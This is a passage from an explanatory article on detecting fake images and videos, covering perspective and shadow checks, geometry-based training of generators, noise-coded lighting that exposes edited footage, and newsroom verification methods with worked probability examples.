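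Consistent perspective was more informative in 2022. All 25 of DALL·E 2's kitchen images failed the perspective test, so a kitchen image that passed probably came from somewhere else. How informative a pass is therefore depends on the generator, and a viewer seldom knows which generator might have made the image.

A contradiction also doesn't show that AI made the picture. Somebody may have combined two photographs, or a phone may have stitched several exposures into a panorama. And many pictures contain nothing to measure. A face in front of a plain wall has no receding parallel lines and perhaps no usable shadow.

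### Geometry as a training target

Sarkar and colleagues suspected that generators would need structural changes or new training objectives, not just more data, to get perspective right. Researchers have since built such objectives. *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* (2023) penalises a model when the edges that lead to a vanishing point differ from those in a real image. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) uses a similar penalty in a tool that repairs the outlines of buildings. The team developed the tool for realism and architectural design, after finding errors in images from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6.1.

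Video generators can learn from geometric scores much as RealGen learned from detector scores. If a scene is rigid, a point in one frame must lie on a particular line in the next, and a program can measure how far it is from that line. *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* (2025) makes several videos from one prompt, ranks them by this distance and trains the model to produce videos more like the better ones. *VIGOR* (2026) reconstructs the scene in 3D and rewards videos whose points land in the right places.

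*GeoFlow* (2026) compares several rewards for tuning a model. When the reward was Gemini's overall judgement of consistency, the tuned model scored 7.260 on a measure of disagreement between views. Using a combination of two geometric measures as the reward lowered this to 4.594, with an aesthetic score close to the best in the comparison. Precise geometric feedback evidently improved consistency more than a general impression did.

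So developers can train models to get geometry right, and geometric contradictions will probably become rarer. Farid wrote in 2022 that this might be only a matter of time. He also pointed out that developers could instead add slight perspective errors on purpose, since viewers rarely notice them and analysts could use them as a mark.

The models used to judge pictures may lag behind the ones that make them. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can read the direction of a shadow, infer it when the shadow is missing and recognise a shadow that doesn't fit the scene. Its full title calls knowledge of shadows "missing" from these models and proposes borrowing it from image generators.

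### Lamps that flicker in code

A generator can learn the general rules of perspective from public images, but not a secret lighting pattern used in only one room. *Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pattern. A small controller makes a lamp slightly brighter and darker in a random sequence, too weakly for most people to notice. Any camera in the room records the pattern, whoever owns the camera.

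For one pixel in a still scene, the brightness at time t is

y(t) = [l + c(t)] · r + n(t)

where l is the lamp's normal brightness, c(t) is the secret code, r is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera from that spot, and n(t) is noise. Someone who knows the code can recover r by multiplying each frame's brightness by the code, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the squared code values.

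Suppose l is 100, r is 0.5 and the code is +1, −1, −1, +1. A forger has pasted an object beside a real wall of the same average brightness.

| Frame | Code | Real wall | Pasted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 2 | −1 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 3 | −1 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 4 | +1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| Recovered value of r | | 0.5 | 0 |

Repeating the calculation for every pixel gives a dim picture of the room lit by that lamp alone, in which the pasted object appears black. Four frames are too few in practice, because random noise of 1 unit per frame would produce an error of 0.5 in r, as large as r itself. Over 450 frames, or 15 seconds of ordinary video, the error falls to about 0.05.

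The code also shows when each part of a video was filmed, because each stretch of video matches one stretch of the code. A cut therefore appears as a jump in the code. Michael and colleagues filmed an interview in which a guest expressed worry about fake political videos, then edited it so that the guest seemed to recommend them. The code showed that the answers in the edited version came from a sound check recorded before the questions.

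The researchers tested the method in nine real settings. In a lecture hall, it exposed a changed slide, an added security camera and a missing word. In a conference room, a lamp and a large monitor flickered in different codes, which gave two separate pictures of the room. A toy they had added to the table reflected neither light and cast no shadow in either picture. At a public event, an audience of more than 100 people did not notice the flicker.

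Press conferences, debates and interviews suit the method best, because the organiser controls the lights but not the cameras. The researchers modified an LED lamp that cost less than $50, and an ordinary screen needs no new hardware. *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (2025) describes a system from Columbia University and MIT that also uses imperceptible changes in light to protect recordings of speeches.

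Both systems must be set up in advance, so neither can help with a street attack or a video from last year. Noise-coded illumination also needs a sequence of frames, so it can't work on a single photograph. Constant movement blurs the recovered picture, and heavy compression damages it. Dark surfaces and overexposed areas carry too little of the code to be useful. The usual way of matching the video to the code failed in sunlight, but the researchers succeeded by concentrating on shaded areas.

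An edit that only recolours a surface is especially hard to detect, because it multiplies the steady light and the coded light by the same factor, so the result looks like a real surface of another colour. The system also requires trust in whoever holds the code. A politician's staff could refuse to check an embarrassing recording, or use the code to make a forgery. Michael and colleagues leave open who should have access to the code and how that person should present the evidence.

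### Evidence from outside the file

Most events that lead to disputed pictures take place under ordinary lights, so newsroom verification teams try to confirm what happened by other means.

They usually start by searching for the earliest copy. If a picture captioned as today's flood was online two years ago, the caption is false, whether or not the picture is real. An early copy may also be larger and less compressed, and it can lead the desk to the person who made it. The desk can then ask that person for the original file, the pictures taken just before and after it, and an account of where they stood.

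The next step is often to find the place. Reporters compare shop signs, road markings, rooflines and hills with maps, satellite images and street-level photographs. Once they know the place, they can check weather records and the position of the sun. On level ground, the sun's height above the horizon follows from

tan(height of the sun) = height of object / length of shadow

If a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow 2.4 metres long, the sun is 37° above the horizon. At midday in London in late June, the sun is at about 62° and the shadow would be just under 1 metre long, so a caption that gives that time and place must be wrong. A generated image could avoid this contradiction by chance, or because a careful forger chose the right shadow.

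Other cameras and witnesses are harder to fake if they are independent. Suppose each of three witnesses is five times as likely to report an event if it happened as if it didn't. If they don't know one another's accounts, their reports together raise the odds that it happened by a factor of 125. If two of them are repeating what they read in the first one's post, the factor is still 5. Verification desks try to establish who filmed each clip before they count it as separate support, because a forger who can generate one view of a scene can also generate a second.

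### The café video

Outside evidence settled whether the café video of Benjamin Netanyahu was authentic. Taken literally, Hive's score of 96.9% means odds of 31 to 1 that the video was fake. Reversing those odds, to 31 to 1 that it was authentic, would require other evidence nearly 1,000 times as likely to appear if the video was authentic as if it was fake.

An authentic video with the same blurred background would probably have scored about as high, so Hive's result was only weak evidence that the video was AI-generated. The matching footage from the café therefore didn't have to be very strong evidence to outweigh it.

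A forger can copy a room's furniture from published photographs but can't copy a detail that nobody has published yet, so a match on an unpublished detail is stronger evidence that a video is authentic. The date of the video also matters, because the dispute was about whether Netanyahu was still alive. An authentic clip from a year earlier would match the café just as well, but it wouldn't show that he was still alive.

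The detectors made the opposite mistake with the golf-course pictures of Donald Trump, and the useful clue was the lack of outside evidence. Such a lack points to a fake when a real event would have left other traces. If a real scene involving a president had a 90% chance of producing a second picture or a reliable witness, and a fake had no chance of producing either, finding neither would multiply the odds of a fake by ten. For a private quarrel with a 10% chance of leaving such a trace, the odds would rise by only 11%.

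### Time and reach

This work is slow. An image search takes minutes, but finding a street or reaching a witness can take days, and some searches fail. If one check takes two hours, a reporter can complete four in a working day, while even a slow detector can process tens of thousands of images. Expert geometric analysis is also scarce. Journalists and researchers contact Farid daily, according to Longreads, and *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back* (Kupferschmidt, 2026) reports that sophisticated fakes increasingly test such methods. Newsrooms must therefore choose which pictures to check, and a false one may reach most of its audience before they finish checking it.

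Some pictures and recordings offer investigators almost nothing to check. A portrait on a dating profile doesn't show an event, and an intimate image may show a room that no outsider can identify. A recorded phone call has no skyline or weather to check. In a war zone or during an internet shutdown, other footage may exist but be impossible to obtain, and contacting witnesses may endanger them.
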